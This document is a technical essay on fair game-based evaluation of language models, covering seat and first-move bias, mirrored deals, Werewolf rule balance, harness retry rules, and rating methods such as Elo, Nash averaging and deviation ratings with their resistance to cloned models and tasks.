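A test is fair if two identical models have the same expected score, though one may still win by luck. Fairness is a minimum requirement, since even a coin toss meets it.

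### How an uneven schedule creates a false lead

Suppose that the first mover wins 60% of games between equal players, that there are no draws, and that two copies of one model play 40 games. If copy A moves first in 30 of them, its expected number of wins is

$$30 \times 0.6 + 10 \times 0.4 = 22,$$

or 55%. On the Elo scale this is a lead of $400\log_{10}(0.55/0.45) \approx 35$ points over an identical model. If each copy moves first in 20 games, both expect $12 + 8 = 20$ wins and the lead disappears.

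More generally, if the first mover wins a share $f$ of games between equals and A moves first in a share $s$ of them, A's expected score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(f - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The bias is zero if either $s$ or $f$ is one half. An evaluator can therefore remove it by giving both models the first move equally often, or by changing the rules until moving first gives no advantage.

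Playing more games on the same uneven schedule doesn't remove the bias. Over 40 games the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so a 5-point bias is hard to notice. Over 4,000 games the standard error is only 0.8 points, so the evaluator would confidently report a false lead.

### Taking turns

In Game Arena's chess tournament, each model played 20 games as White and 20 as Black against every opponent. White's advantage in chess is small, but other games are less even. Plomecka and colleagues report that the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games of Dark Hex. The first mover's advantage between equal models is probably larger, because a much stronger model wins from either seat. If such a mismatched pair takes turns moving first, the first mover wins half the games, which pulls the average toward 50%.

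Taking turns moving first makes the test fair, but a large first-mover advantage still makes differences in skill look smaller. Suppose a model has odds of two to one against another when the order of play doesn't matter, which is a lead of 120 Elo points. They then play a game in which the first mover would have odds of nine to one if the players were equally skilled. If these odds multiply, the stronger model wins 95% of its games moving first and 18% moving second. It wins 56% on average, which corresponds to a lead of only 45 points.

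Balance can also break down after the schedule is drawn up. Plomecka and colleagues' scheduler ends lopsided pairings early, so it could stop after only one of two paired games. It therefore keeps the missing game on its list of candidates even when the pairing's result already looks clear.

Failed games cause a similar problem. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had twelve models play 50 computer-generated betting games that the models could not have read about. The researchers ran each deal twice with the seats swapped, removed time-outs and other defective games, and kept only complete pairs. This keeps the seats balanced, but it may help a model that tends to run out of time in difficult positions, because those games no longer count.

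### Adjusting the rules instead

Covering every seating takes many games when there are more than two players. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied four-player Mahjong in *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players*, using conventional Mahjong programs, not language models. In 557,056 games that a championship-winning program played against itself, the first seat won 26.19% of the time and the last seat 22.45%.

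Mahjong players usually even out the differences between seats by changing seats over several games, but online they often play a single game with strangers. Wang and colleagues propose compensation points, like those White receives in Go for moving second. They deduct 1.0 and 0.4 points per game from the first two seats and add 0.3 and 1.1 to the last two, which cancels the average differences in score.

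To test this, they ranked four programs by playing all 24 possible seatings with the same tiles, and repeated this 1,024 times with new tiles. When the programs stayed in fixed seats, the third- and fourth-place programs, which were only 0.2 points per game apart in the full comparison, swapped places. Compensation points restored the order. In one of four further seatings, two close programs finished in the wrong order despite the compensation.

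A fixed compensation also assumes that every player gains the same amount from a seat. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025) found that most models' win rates differed by less than five percentage points between moving first and moving second, but Gemini 2 Flash's was 13.2 points higher when it moved first, and GPT-4o's was 21.7 points lower. Some of this may be chance, but if the differences are real, a handicap that reduced the imbalance for one of these models would increase it for the other. Alternating seats avoids this problem because the evaluator doesn't need to know the size or direction of the advantage.

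The same objection applies to seat baselines measured with simple programs. *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* (2025) measured the opening player's advantage in sets of 10,000 games between such programs, then reported language models' results relative to fixed seats. The baseline is useful only if the seat helps a language model about as much as it helped the programs.

*GENSTRAT*'s generator rejects a game if one seat wins more than 65% of the decided deals when both players move at random. This is a reasonable way to remove badly lopsided games, but random play can hide an advantage that only skilled players can use. In Four in a Row, for example, the first player can force a win, but this helps little if they can't find the right moves. Shadarevian and colleagues also swap the seats, so they don't depend on this check for fairness.

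### Mirrored hands and shared seeds

Giving models equal turns in each seat removes the seat advantage, but one model may still get better cards. In a mirrored match, the models play the same deal twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Suppose model A holds two aces and wins 30 chips, then model B holds the aces in the mirrored hand and wins 22. A finishes 8 chips ahead, or 4 per hand, whereas the first hand alone would have put it 30 ahead, mostly because of the aces.

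Let $s$ be A's true advantage per hand, $L$ the value of holding the better cards, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ everything else that varies. A's results in the two hands are $s + L + e_1$ and $s - L + e_2$, and their average is

$$s + \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2}.$$

Giving both models the same cards across two runs cancels the luck of the deal, but other variation remains. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can play the same cards differently. Models also bet different amounts. If A goes all in before the last card and B makes only a small bet with the same hand, A gains far more from a lucky last card. In Game Arena's poker, the histories shown to the models also diverged between the two runs, even though the deck was the same.

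Software can mirror other games of chance by reusing the random seed, a number that determines all of the program's random draws. Plomecka and colleagues did this for bargaining as well as poker. Treating the mirrored games as pairs narrowed the confidence intervals by 12% in bargaining and 10% in poker. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of games, matching that precision without pairing would take about 28% more games in bargaining and 23% more in poker. These figures are for results scored as wins, draws and losses, and the gain could be different for chips won.

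Chess has no random events for a seed to repeat, so swapping colors is enough.

### Balancing the roles in Werewolf

In Werewolf, the village and the Werewolves have different chances of winning. Assigning roles at random still gives identical models the same expected score, but a model can draw the stronger side more often by luck. This luck affects scores more when one side usually wins.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested four sets of rules before their tournament. Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight seats in 500 games under each set.

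| | Doctor may protect himself | Doctor may protect the same player on consecutive nights | After a tied vote | First to speak and vote | Village wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | Yes | Yes | Random player leaves | Random | 73.4% |
| **No self-protection** | No | Yes | Random player leaves | Random | 72.4% |
| **Fixed order** | No | Yes | Nobody leaves | Fixed | 60.6% |
| **Balanced** | No | No | Nobody leaves | Rotates | 56.7% |

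The researchers wanted to stop a simple plan that worked too well under the standard rules. The Seer immediately told everyone who he was. The Doctor then protected him every night, so the Werewolves couldn't kill him and he could keep learning and revealing other players' roles. Under the balanced rules, the Doctor can't protect the Seer two nights in a row, which gives the Werewolves a chance to kill him.

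The experiment doesn't show that this change balanced the game. The largest drop, 11.8 points, came with the new rules on ties and speaking order, while the Doctor could still protect the same player every night. One possible reason is that a tied vote used to exile someone at random, who might be a Werewolf, and now exiles no one. The ban on consecutive protection was introduced along with a rotating order, and the drop was only 3.9 points. With 500 games under each set of rules, the margin of error for that difference is about 6 points, so it could be due to chance. Changing one rule at a time would have separated the effects.

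Self-play by one model is also a weak measure of balance. The 56.7% rate depends on how well Gemini 3 Pro Preview lies as a Werewolf compared with how well it detects lies as a villager. A model that lies less well might lose far more often as a Werewolf under the same rules. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that the rate varies with the model and use it mainly to compare rule sets, but a rule's effect could also differ between models. Repeating the experiment with two or three other models would be a better test.

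Even so, the new rules probably reduced the role of luck. A player is a Werewolf in 25% of games on average, but a share of 30% over 30 games would be ordinary. Those extra Werewolf roles lower a model's expected win rate by 2.3 points if the village wins 73.4% of games, but by only 0.7 points if it wins 56.7%. The researchers also rated each role separately, which deals with the same problem after the games are over.

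### Instructions and scoring

Equal expected scores also require both models to use the same harness, since a new harness can raise a model's rating, as it apparently did for Claude Opus 4.6.

When both sides use the same harness, identical models have equal chances whatever the prompt contains, but the prompt can still favor one kind of model over another. For example, a prompt that omits the objective favors models that happen to guess it.

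The objective given to the models must also match how they are scored. Shadarevian and colleagues told models to maximize their expected chips and ranked them by chips won. When they ranked the same models by games won, the order changed (rank correlation 0.77). Ranking by wins would have penalized models for following the instructions, since a player who maximizes chips may accept many small losses for a few large gains.

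Plomecka and colleagues' poker matches may have this problem. They describe the players' aim as winning as many chips as possible in the long run, but they score only which player finishes a match ahead. A model well ahead near the end could protect its win by folding, whereas one still trying to maximize its chips would keep taking risks.

Familiar formats favor models that have read about the game. Game Arena writes its poker prompt in the style of hand histories from the website PokerStars and asks models to reason in terms such as "pot odds" and "fold equity." The researchers chose this format because models had probably seen it often, so confusion about notation would be less likely to obscure how well they play. However, this makes the test less informative about how a model would handle an unfamiliar game.

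### Illegal moves, retries and defaults

Harnesses also differ in how much help they give a model that makes mistakes:

| | Prompt lists the legal moves | After an invalid reply | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game Arena chess** | No | Up to three retries | The model loses the game |
| **Game Arena poker** | No | One retry | The model checks, or folds if there is a bet to call |
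| ***GENSTRAT*** | Yes | Software tries to repair the format | Software plays a random legal move |

A list of legal moves helps models that lose track of the position. It can also give away part of the answer, because a chess player in check may have only one or two legal replies. Leaving out the list favors models that can follow the board accurately, which is part of playing chess but a different skill from choosing a good move.

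Retries help models that make occasional mistakes. Suppose a model's reply is illegal 10% of the time and each attempt is independent. Without retries, it would forfeit 98.5% of its 40-turn games. With three retries, it forfeits only if four attempts in a row fail, which happens with probability $0.1^4$ per turn, or about 0.4% per game. If 30% of its replies are illegal, it forfeits about 28% of games even with three retries. The true risk is probably higher, because a model that has misread the board may repeat its mistake. A model's retries in Game Arena also varied with the strength of its opponent, so one error rate can't describe a model in every match.

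The results also depend on what happens when a model fails to give a legal move. Losing the game is the harshest penalty and favors reliable models. In poker, checking by default usually does little harm, while folding gives up everything the model has already bet on the hand. In Game Arena's Werewolf, a model that uses up its retries forfeits its turn, which may also hurt its teammates. A random legal move could be harmless or disastrous, but *GENSTRAT* used one for at most 0.33% of moves, so the rule hardly affects its ranking.

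Harsh penalties also reward the failing model's opponents. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents to play four games. In Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf, a few models made unusually many errors, so other agents could rise in the ranking because their opponents failed, not because they lied or reasoned well. The organizers consider the results of the prisoner's dilemma and Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, much easier to interpret.

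Such errors can make a test unfair even for identical agents if they meet different opponents. Suppose two copies of an agent each play 50 games and win half of those that finish normally. If opponents forfeit 10 games to one copy and 5 to the other, their expected win rates are 60% and 55%. To address this, the organizers released a fixed set of strong agents that rarely cause errors. A new agent plays them in a schedule that balances the roles, and the results show which agent caused each error.

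Evaluators can also keep the failures but score them separately, as clembench does. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* does this for 57 models and about 38,000 matches, some of them with human players. Its model estimates how likely a game is to end early, through a time-out or repeated invalid moves, and, separately, who wins if it doesn't end early.

### Limits on time and length

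Models given the same reasoning limit don't necessarily use equal resources. In Plomecka and colleagues' chess games, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 1,500 tokens per turn and Grok 4.7 about 30,000, yet Opus 5.5 had the higher rating. A cap of 10,000 tokens would have interrupted many of Grok 4.7's turns but left most of Opus 5.5's unaffected. Tightening a cap shifts the advantage from models that benefit from reasoning at length to models that reason briefly.

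Extra reasoning seems to help. In *GENSTRAT*, a larger thinking budget was associated with better results in all four model families tested, although the effect was statistically clear in only one. A ranking therefore applies to the thinking budgets the models were given. Plomecka and colleagues also compare ratings with cost per turn, which is more useful than the rating alone to someone paying for the model.

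Time limits raise the same issue. Game Arena's poker allows 60 minutes per action, which presumably lets slow models do better than they would in a live conversation. Memory limits also matter in long games. If a Werewolf log is too long for a model, the harness keeps the latest 75% and tries again, cutting more if necessary. Models that can read longer texts keep the early votes and accusations, which may be what exposes a liar.

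### Credit within a team

A model on a winning team may have contributed a lot or nothing. Filling each team with copies of one model avoids this problem but doesn't test how well the model works with other models. Game Arena's Werewolf puts different models on the same team, so researchers need a way to estimate each one's contribution.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use a substitution index. Let $C$ be the group of models that fill one role in a game, such as the two Werewolves, and let $V(C)$ be that group's win rate. For every group that contains model $a$, they calculate how the win rate changes if model $b$ takes $a$'s place, then average:

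$$S(a,b) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}_a|}\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}_a}\Big[V(C) - V\big((C \setminus \{a\}) \cup \{b\}\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{C}_a$ is the set of groups that contain $a$.

Suppose $a$ wins 60% of its games as a Werewolf with partner $x$, and $b$ wins 50% with the same partner, a difference of $+10$ points. With partner $y$, $a$ wins 40% and $b$ wins 44%, a difference of $-4$ points. The average difference is $S(a,b) = +3$ points, so $a$ is the better teammate overall, although $b$ works better with $y$.

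A positive index therefore means that replacing $a$ with $b$ makes the team worse. The paper interprets a positive value the opposite way, as a benefit to the team. This looks like a sign error, because the charts and conclusions present Gemini 3 Pro Preview as an improvement in every role, which is consistent with its first place in the tournament. Anyone who reuses the formula should either reverse the subtraction or read positive values as favoring $a$.

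The index compares models playing with the same partners, which a plain win rate doesn't do. It is less precise for large groups. Eight models can fill the four Villager seats in 330 ways if repeats are allowed, so 31,472 games give an average of about 95 games per combination. The formula counts every combination equally, including those with very few games. For the Seer and the Doctor, who have no partner in the same role, the index is the difference between two models' win rates.

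The researchers also tried ranking all 28 pairs of different models as teammates, but the results were too close to be useful. They suggest missing data as a possible cause, because 368 of the 756 entries in their comparison table were empty. However, 336 of those had to be empty because their method compares two pairs only if the pairs have no model in common. Only 32 of the 420 possible comparisons lacked games, so small differences between the pairs are a more likely explanation.

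## Rating theory: from game results to a ranking

Fair matches don't guarantee a sensible ranking. An evaluator has to turn each model's results against many opponents into one number, such as an average score, and that number depends on which opponents took part. A developer that enters five versions of one model changes every model's average.

### How a copy changes the averages

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows the problem with three players in a cycle. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Each player wins half of its games on average, so all three have the same Elo rating. Now suppose someone enters a second copy of C.

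| | Average win rate without the copy | Average win rate with the copy | Weighted win rate with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 36.7% | 50% |
| **B** | 50% | 63.3% | 50% |
| **C** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Copy of C** | | 50% | 50% |

B now has two opponents that it usually beats, and A has two that it usually loses to. Balduzzi and colleagues report that B's Elo rating rises from 0 to 63 and A's falls from 0 to −63, although no player has changed how it plays. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of games gives a larger change, about 72 points each way.

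The last column weights the opponents instead of counting them equally. To find the weights, imagine two people who each enter one player in a match and want to win it. Someone who always enters A will lose to someone who enters C, and the same problem arises with B and C. Without the copy, the only equilibrium is to enter each player a third of the time. With the copy, A and B keep their thirds and the two Cs can share the remaining third, a sixth each. Counting a match against oneself as even, A's expected score against this mixture is

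$$\tfrac13(0.5) + \tfrac13(0.9) + \tfrac16(0.1) + \tfrac16(0.1) = 0.5,$$

and the others also score 0.5. A rating method has clone invariance if adding copies leaves the other ratings unchanged, as it does here.

Copies distort Elo ratings only when the Bradley–Terry model fits the results badly. If odds multiply as the model assumes, extra copies of a player add more evidence for the same ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the model fits perfectly only if, for every three players,

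$$\ln\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}} + \ln\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}} + \ln\frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}} = 0,$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that A beats B. In the example each term is $\ln 9$, so the sum is about 6.6.

The sum can also differ from zero without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52% and A beats C in 90%. With ten copies of B in the pool, the Elo ratings imply that A beats C in only about 63% of games, because the many close games against B outweigh the lopsided ones between A and C.

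Cycles occur among strong players. In one set of Go results that Balduzzi and colleagues analyze, one version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second version won every game against a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues extended Elo with extra numbers for each player that can represent cycles, and the extended ratings predicted the likelier winner in all three pairings. Copies of a player can still distort these ratings, so better predictions don't by themselves make a ranking clone-invariant.

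### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' solution, Nash averaging, rates each player by its expected result against an equilibrium mixture of players, using the log-odds of winning as the payoff. The method also works when models face tasks instead of each other. The evaluation is then treated as a zero-sum game in which one player picks a model to maximize the score and the other picks a task to minimize it.

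The researchers give an example in which one task has a near-copy:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Near-copy of task 3 | Average of the first three | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.8 |
| **Model B** | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.8 |
| **Model C** | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 |

The near-copy turns the ranking upside down. At the equilibrium for these scores, the task player picks task 1 with probability 23/33 and task 3 with probability 10/33. Models A and C then have the same expected score:

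$$\tfrac{23}{33}(89) + \tfrac{10}{33}(76) = \tfrac{23}{33}(79) + \tfrac{10}{33}(99) \approx 85.06.$$

Model B gets 85. The near-copy has no weight, so including it in the test doesn't change these ratings. But task 2 has no weight either, so A's 19-point lead over C on that task doesn't affect the ratings.

Equilibria are easy to work with when two players have opposed interests. Linear programming finds one quickly. If there are several, they all give the players the same expected payoffs, and a strategy from one is still a best reply to the opponent's strategy from another. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as possible. This equilibrium is always unique, so two evaluators with the same results will get the same ratings.

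A small change in the results can still cause a large change in the ratings. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time and C beats A 51% of the time. This is a cycle, so Nash averaging rates all three equally. If C instead beats A 49% of the time, A has a winning record against both opponents and gets all the weight. B's rating then depends entirely on its games against A, of which it wins 18%, so B drops from a tie for first to a distant last even though none of its own results changed.

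### Why more players make it harder

Comparing two models on a prompt involves three choices: the prompt and each model. Nash averaging doesn't extend easily to three players, or to two players whose interests partly agree.

In the stag hunt, the ranking depends on which equilibrium we use. As before, the stag pays 4 with a partner and 0 alone, and the hare pays 3 if the other hunter chose the stag and 2 otherwise. Suppose we rate each option by how much a player would gain or lose by switching to it. If both hunters choose the stag, switching to the hare loses 1, so the stag has a rating of 0 and the hare −1. If both choose the hare, switching to the stag loses 2, so the hare has a rating of 0 and the stag −2. In a third equilibrium, each hunter chooses the stag two thirds of the time and the options tie. The payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium to use.

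With three players, zero-sum payoffs no longer settle which equilibrium to use. Adding a third player who makes no choices and loses whatever the hunters win makes the game zero-sum, but it still has the same three equilibria. Equilibria are also harder to compute than in two-player zero-sum games. Researchers know of no method that quickly finds a Nash equilibrium in every three-player zero-sum game, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt that such a method exists.

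### The king, the rebel and the prompt

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-player game for rating models on platforms such as Chatbot Arena. The prompt player picks a prompt, and the king and the rebel each pick a model. A judge compares the two models' answers.

| | King's payoff | Rebel's payoff | Prompt player's payoff |
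|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge strongly prefers the king's model** | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Judge weakly prefers the rebel's model** | −½ | ½ | ½ |
| **Judge finds two different models equal** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **King and rebel picked the same model** | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The prompt player does well by finding prompts that separate the models, regardless of which one wins. The penalty in the last row discourages the rebel from copying the king. Without it, both could settle on the strongest model, every comparison would be a tie, and the prompt player would have no reason to prefer one prompt to another.

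A model's rating is the amount the king would gain or lose by switching to it:

$$r(a) = u(a, x_{\text{others}}) - u(x),$$

where $x$ is the equilibrium and $u$ is the king's expected payoff. Suppose the king expects 0.20 at the equilibrium but would get 0.05 by always picking a certain model. That model's rating is −0.15. No rating can be above zero, because the king would then have a reason to switch. Every model that the king picks with positive probability has a rating of exactly zero.

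The researchers still have to choose among the equilibria. They start with every player choosing at random, then gradually make options with higher payoffs more likely until the players choose only best replies. In almost every game, this path leads to a single equilibrium.

However, the starting point depends on how many copies of each option there are. In the stag hunt, a hunter who chooses at random has a 50% chance of picking the stag. The stag is the better choice only if the other hunter's chance of picking it is above two thirds, so the path leads both hunters to the hare. If each hunter's list of options includes the stag three times and the hare once, the chance of picking the stag at random rises to 75%, so the path leads both hunters to the stag and the ratings reverse.

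Ordinary entropy causes this problem. Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i x_i \ln x_i$, is highest when every listed option has the same probability, so three copies of the stag receive three shares. Liu and colleagues replace it with affinity entropy, which takes the similarity of the options into account. In the version they use for their experiments,

$$H(x) = 1 - \sum_i \big((Ux)_i\big)^2.$$

To construct $U$, they first give every two options a similarity between 0 and 1, with 1 for exact copies. They then rescale each column of this similarity matrix so that its squares sum to 1. If some options are exact copies and the others are completely dissimilar, the formula becomes

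$$H(x) = 1 - \sum_c m_c^2,$$

where $m_c$ is the total probability of all the copies of option $c$. Choosing at random from the list with three stags gives $1 - 0.75^2 - 0.25^2 = 0.375$. Giving the stag and the hare half each gives 0.5, the highest possible value, and it doesn't matter how the three stags share their half. The path starts from 50% again, however many copies there are.

Liu and colleagues measure how similar two options are by comparing their payoffs. If $D$ is the average squared difference between the payoffs, the similarity is $e^{-D/(2\sigma)^2}$. Two differently worded prompts can therefore count as copies if they separate the models in the same way. The constant $\sigma$ determines how close the payoffs must be, and a large value would merge prompts that test different things. The prompt player's payoff ignores which model won, so the measure also has the odd result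 that two prompts favoring opposite models by the same margins count as similar.

### A test with hostile prompts

The researchers tested the method on the 500 ArenaHard prompts, with answers from 17 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared each pair of answers eight times, for a total of more than half a million judgments. The equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, though a few models moved up or down a place or two.

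They then attacked the top-ranked model, which was also Gemini 1.5 Pro, by adding copies of prompts on which it tended to do badly. After 250 copies, its Elo rank had fallen well below first, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500. When the researchers used Shannon entropy instead of affinity entropy, the copies changed the equilibrium ranking too, so a rule that picks a single equilibrium isn't enough to protect a ranking from copies.

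Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging its own answers and may have favored them, so its first place is weak evidence that it was the best model. Any such bias doesn't undermine the test of copies, because both rating methods used the same judgments, but Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results as an objective assessment. The guarantee covers only exact copies, although the researchers found that near-copies changed the equilibrium rankings gradually.

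They also simulated developers competing for the highest rating. Each model had a level of ability in several skills, and each new model was the one with the highest rating under the method being tested. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialized in whichever skill the prompts tested most, and adding prompts that separated the average pair of models made them specialize further. Under equilibrium ratings, the models improved across more skills, because new prompts were rated highly when they exposed differences between the current best models. A leaderboard could plausibly influence development in this way, but the simulated developers aimed only for a high rating.

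### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu et al., 2025) avoids choosing among equilibria by selecting the ratings directly. Its method lets players coordinate through a shared signal. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a recommended action from the signal, and no player can expect to gain by doing something else after seeing their own recommendation. For example, both hunters could choose the stag if a coin lands heads and the hare if it lands tails. A hunter who sees heads knows that the other has seen it too, and so has no reason to choose the hare.

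A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no player has a reason to commit to one fixed action before seeing the signal, which is a weaker requirement. Every Nash equilibrium meets both requirements. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, which makes the calculations much easier because linear programming works with any number of players.

An action's deviation rating is what a player would gain by ignoring the signal and always taking that action. Marris and colleagues look for the signal that makes the largest of these gains as low as possible. They fix the ratings that can't go any lower, then repeat this for the remaining actions until every action has a rating. Several signals may do this, but they all give the same ratings.

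In the stag hunt, the best signal sends both hunters after the stag two thirds of the time and after the hare one third of the time. Each expects

$$\tfrac23(4) + \tfrac13(2) = \tfrac{10}{3}.$$

A hunter who always chose the stag would get $\tfrac23(4) = \tfrac83$, and one who always chose the hare would get $\tfrac23(3) + \tfrac13(2) = \tfrac83$. Both options therefore have a rating of $-\tfrac23$. The method ranks them as tied, whereas the three Nash equilibria gave three different rankings.

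Adding a copy of a strategy doesn't change the deviation ratings. A second stag option duplicates a condition already in the calculation and lets stag's probability be split between the copies, but neither changes which gains are possible. In two-player zero-sum games, deviation ratings differ from Nash averaging only by a constant.

Marris and colleagues applied the method to LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks with stored answers. Two players each picked a model, and a third picked a task. The first two competed on the difference between their models' scores on that task, and the third received the size of that difference. Four models tied for first: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each did especially well on different tasks, such as code generation for Claude and summarizing for Gemini. The tie shows that the best choice depends on the task, but it doesn't help someone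 who needs one model for everything.

Both methods need a complete table of payoffs, which grows quickly. With 17 models and 500 prompts, a game with two model players has $17 \times 17 \times 500 = 144{,}500$ combinations. Liu and colleagues say their method can handle tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts on ordinary hardware, but collecting the judgments may take more resources than the calculation.

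### The Werewolf rating game

In Game Arena's Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues replaced the prompt player with a role player, who picks the Werewolf, Seer, Doctor or Villager role. The other two players each pick a model. If $v(a, \text{role})$ is model $a$'s win rate in that role, the payoffs are

$$u_A = v(a, \text{role}) - v(b, \text{role}), \qquad u_B = -u_A, \qquad u_{\text{role}} = |u_A|.$$

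Suppose one model wins 60% of its games as the Seer and another wins 50%. If the role player picks the Seer, the player with the better model gets 0.10, the other gets −0.10 and the role player gets 0.10. If all models win equally often in a role, the role player gets 0 for picking it.

The researchers rejected a Nash equilibrium because it might put all its weight on the most discriminating role, which would make the ratings very sensitive to luck in that role. They used a correlated equilibrium instead. Formally, a probability distribution $\sigma$ over combinations of actions is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$, recommended action $a$ and alternative $a'$,

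$$\sum_{o} \sigma(a, o)\,\big[u_i(a', o) - u_i(a, o)\big] \le 0,$$

where $o$ runs over the other players' actions. There are usually many such distributions, and the researchers chose the one with maximum entropy to include as many models and roles as possible. This makes sense as a precaution against noise, since no single role's results can easily dominate the ratings.

However, they describe the criterion only as maximum entropy. If they mean ordinary Shannon entropy, the ratings aren't clone-invariant, as Liu and colleagues showed experimentally. That matters little with eight models and four roles, but it would matter if developers could enter as many versions of a model as they liked.

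Before solving the game, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also replaced each payoff, the difference between two win rates, with the probability that a random draw around one would exceed a random draw around the other. This probability moves toward one half as the spread of the draws increases. But the standard deviation they give, $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$ for a win rate $v$, is that of a single game and doesn't shrink as a model plays more. Win rates of 60% and 50% become a probability of about 56%, whether they come from a hundred games or ten thousand. This makes all comparisons less extreme, but it doesn't distinguish well-measured roles from poorly measured ones.

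### What the equilibrium method added

The researchers also ranked the models with Elo and two voting methods. Copeland's method gives a model one point for each opponent it beats more often than it loses to, and half a point for a tie. Ranked Pairs accepts the pairwise results one by one, starting with the most lopsided, and skips any that would create a cycle. All three produced the same order as the equilibrium ratings.

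This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Copeland and Ranked Pairs always give the same order when there are no cycles or ties, and the full set of results had neither (cycles did appear in smaller samples). Only Elo and the equilibrium method could have produced a different order.

The equilibrium method may still separate close models better. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report that it gave tighter confidence intervals than two other rating systems, a group version of Elo and OpenSkill, which struggled to separate the top models. Their pairwise Elo ratings make the advantage look less consistent:

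| | Pairwise Elo (95% interval) | Equilibrium rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro Preview** | 151 (144 to 160) | 0.10% (−0.01% to 0.21%) |
| **Gemini 3 Flash Preview** | 124 (116 to 132) | −0.36% (−0.67% to −0.05%) |
| **GPT-5.2** | 122 (115 to 130) | −1.12% (−1.72% to −0.52%) |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 110 (103 to 119) | −1.31% (−1.98% to −0.64%) |

The equilibrium ratings separate Gemini 3 Flash Preview from GPT-5.2 much better than Elo does, but Elo better separates GPT-5.2 from Claude Opus 4.5. Both methods rank Gemini 3 Pro Preview clearly first.

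The most useful addition is probably the breakdown by role, which showed, for instance, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was weak as the Seer. An overall Elo rating can't show this, but a table of win rates by role could, without any equilibrium. The equilibrium adds a way to decide how much each role should count, which would matter more in a game where the models' strengths varied more from role to role.

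### Does too much depend on too few tasks?

Equilibrium ratings can depend on only a small part of the available evidence. Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight game-playing programs tested on 54 Atari games, and found that only four of the games had any weight. When they added scores for a human and for a player that moved at random, four games again had weight, but only one of them was from the original four. A program that had tied for first dropped out of first place, although its scores hadn't changed.

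They found a similar problem with language models. AgentBench tests models on eight tasks, and GPT-4 came first on seven of them. Nash averaging gave weight to only two tasks, with 86.5% on web shopping, the one task where GPT-4 wasn't first. GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo as a result. The task player gains when the models score badly, so it puts weight on tasks that expose weaknesses in the best one. Nash averaging is therefore useful for finding a model with no serious weakness, but it's a poor summary of overall performance.

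Liu et al. and Marris et al. partly address this by rewarding the third player for separating models rather than for making them fail. A task on which GPT-4 had a large lead could then receive weight. It is also reasonable to ignore tasks on which all the leading models do equally well if the aim is to rank those models. But the weight can still be very uneven, and Liu et al. acknowledge that a small subset of prompts heavily influences their model ratings.

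Noise makes this concentration more worrying. Suppose two models are equally good on all 500 prompts, and random variation in the judge's verdicts gives each measured difference a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest apparent difference would average about 0.65. A player who looks for large differences will tend to pick such prompts, where the difference is mostly luck. The danger is smaller in Werewolf because it has only four roles and each model played thousands of games.

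Lanctot and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that copies of a task should sometimes affect the ranking. If many users ask for help with spreadsheets, a model that is bad at spreadsheets will disappoint many users, and a method that ignores repeated tasks can't easily reflect this. On this view, the fall in Gemini 1.5 Pro's Elo rank was a distortion only because the researchers had added the prompts to lower its rating, and it would have been correct if the prompts had reflected what users wanted.

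Lanctot and colleagues instead treat each task as a voter who ranks the models. Ten copies of a task then count as ten votes, but some voting methods prevent copies of a model from affecting the result. Copeland's method does not prevent this. In the cycle of A, B and C, it gives each player one point, but adding a copy of C gives B two points, each C one and a half, and A one. Ranked Pairs protects against copies of models, and *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tests it and other ranking algorithms by inserting a cloned agent just above or below the original. Lanctot and colleagues prefer maximal lotteries, which finds an equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are the vote margins.

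| | Protects against copies of models | Protects against copies of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Elo** | No | No |
| **Copeland** | No | No |
| **Ranked Pairs** | Yes | No |
| **Maximal lotteries** | Yes | No |
| **Nash averaging** | Yes | Yes |
| **Liu and colleagues' equilibrium ratings** | Yes | Yes |
| **Deviation ratings** | Yes | Yes |

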